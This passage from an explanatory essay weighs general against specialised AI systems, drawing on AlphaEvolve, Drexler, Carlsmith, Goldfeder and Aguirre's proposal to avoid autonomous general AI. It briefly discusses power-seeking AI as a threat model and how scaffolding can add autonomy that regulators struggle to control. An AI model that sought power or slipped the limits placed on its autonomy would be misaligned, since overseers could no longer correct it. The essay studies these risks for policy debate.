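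Each of these programs is very narrow because it simulates only one game, but the general model can write a new program whenever the game changes. ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar without Schema. It described each game with logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

Google DeepMind's work on multiplying matrices allows a more direct comparison. In 2022 it adapted AlphaZero's training method to build AlphaTensor, a specialised system that searches for faster procedures. In 2025 it introduced AlphaEvolve, in which general Gemini models write programs, a computer scores them, and the models try to improve the best ones. The general models got a better result for 4 × 4 matrices, though they did so by writing specialised programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two such matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since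 1969. AlphaTensor had improved on that method only for arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1.

A general system can also call an existing specialised one. If someone planning an outdoor wedding asks a language model for advice, it could get a forecast from a weather model rather than predict the weather itself. Language models might then handle the customer's whole request while increasing demand for weather forecasts. In such a market, general systems displace specialised ones mainly as the product people use directly.

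### What will developers build?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could do nearly everything people want without any single generally intelligent system. Developers already build AI for particular services, such as translation, and they are automating more and more of the development work. If they automate all of it, they will have a service that produces new services on request. The collection of services could then learn to do any task, while each service would have a limited job and stop when that job was done.

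Drexler thought some systems would need broad knowledge to do a narrow job. A good translator, for example, needs to know about law, cooking and football to translate texts on those subjects. On his view, then, pretraining could favour broad knowledge even if the market favoured narrow products.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the opposing incentives. He focused on systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the wider world well enough to see how power over it works. These properties partly overlap with breadth, since a system with a realistic picture of the wider world needs to know about many subjects.

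Carlsmith gave three reasons why developers might build AI systems that can plan and have wide awareness. Many valuable jobs, such as running a company, require someone to combine different skills and respond to surprises. The cheapest way to build a system for one task may be to train a general one and then adapt it. Finally, planning and wide awareness may develop as by-products when developers train a system to be more sophisticated. He estimated an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, assuming they become possible and affordable.

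The second reason has held up especially well. o1-ioi began as o1, Frieder's puzzle-solver began as an open language model, and Google DeepMind prepared Gemini for the Olympiad instead of building a new mathematics-only network. Specialising an existing general model usually takes fewer resources than collecting enough data to build a specialist from scratch. The exceptions are fields such as weather and protein structure, where the data are plentiful and very different from text.

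Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless predict that markets will reward specialists, because every system has limited capacity. They compare AI systems to firms and species, which disappear when they don't perform well enough in their environment. An animal that can live anywhere rarely has the best traits for any one place.

Specialised systems have done better than general ones on proteins and weather, and probably on high-volume routine work. General systems have so far done better in mathematics and programming, which are among the tasks companies put the most effort into. One reason may be that most jobs combine several tasks. A programmer reads emails, works out what a client wants, writes code and explains it. Ten specialised systems, each slightly better at one step, may do worse overall than a single general system if they misinterpret each other's output.

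Goldfeder and colleagues have a possible answer, because they count some general models as evidence for specialisation. Many language models send each piece of text to only a few of their internal sections, called experts. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an admission that specialisation works. They also allow that a system that folded both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it had separate parts for each. They may be right about how such systems work internally, but this argument weakens their prediction about markets. If a single product with specialised parts counts as a specialist, the prediction would come true even if customers bought general systems for everything.

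Drexler's prediction has a similar difficulty. A general model that writes a new simulator for every game looks rather like his service that produces services. But he expected people to be able to keep the parts separate, with clear limits on each. Schema is as capable as he expected, but it lacks those limits because one model works out the goal, builds the tool and decides how to use it.

### Could people stop at powerful tools?

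Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity not build AGI, which he defines as a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system with one or two of these properties can be a useful tool under human control, while one with all three could replace people. AlphaFold, for instance, is extremely good at its task, but it is narrow and does not act on its own. Aguirre would limit the computing power available for training and running the largest systems, and would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

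How much this proposal would sacrifice depends on how well specialised tools can do the work. If Goldfeder and colleagues were right about every field, giving up AGI would mean losing little, and customers would mostly choose specialised systems without any law. That is roughly the situation now in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. In mathematics and programming, though, the best systems are currently general, so a rule that allowed only narrow systems would exclude them. Specialised provers such as Aristotle might eventually catch up, but nobody knows how long that would take.

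Aguirre's definition allows a compromise that gives up less. A model could be both general and highly intelligent as long as it had little autonomy, so a mathematician could still work with one on a proof. Carlsmith's first reason suggests that companies would resist this, because much of the commercial value comes from handing over a whole job without having to supervise it.

A rule that allowed general models only as tools would also be hard to enforce. Schema turned existing models into much more effective independent players without changing their parameters, and Frieder did something similar with a model that anyone can download. In both cases, autonomy came partly from ordinary software that outsiders had written around the model. A regulator that approved a general model as a tool would therefore have to control what people connected to it, which is much harder once the model is public.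 Generality is easier to restrict before training, when a developer is still choosing the data, because giving a better memory to a model trained only on proteins will not enable it to run a company.
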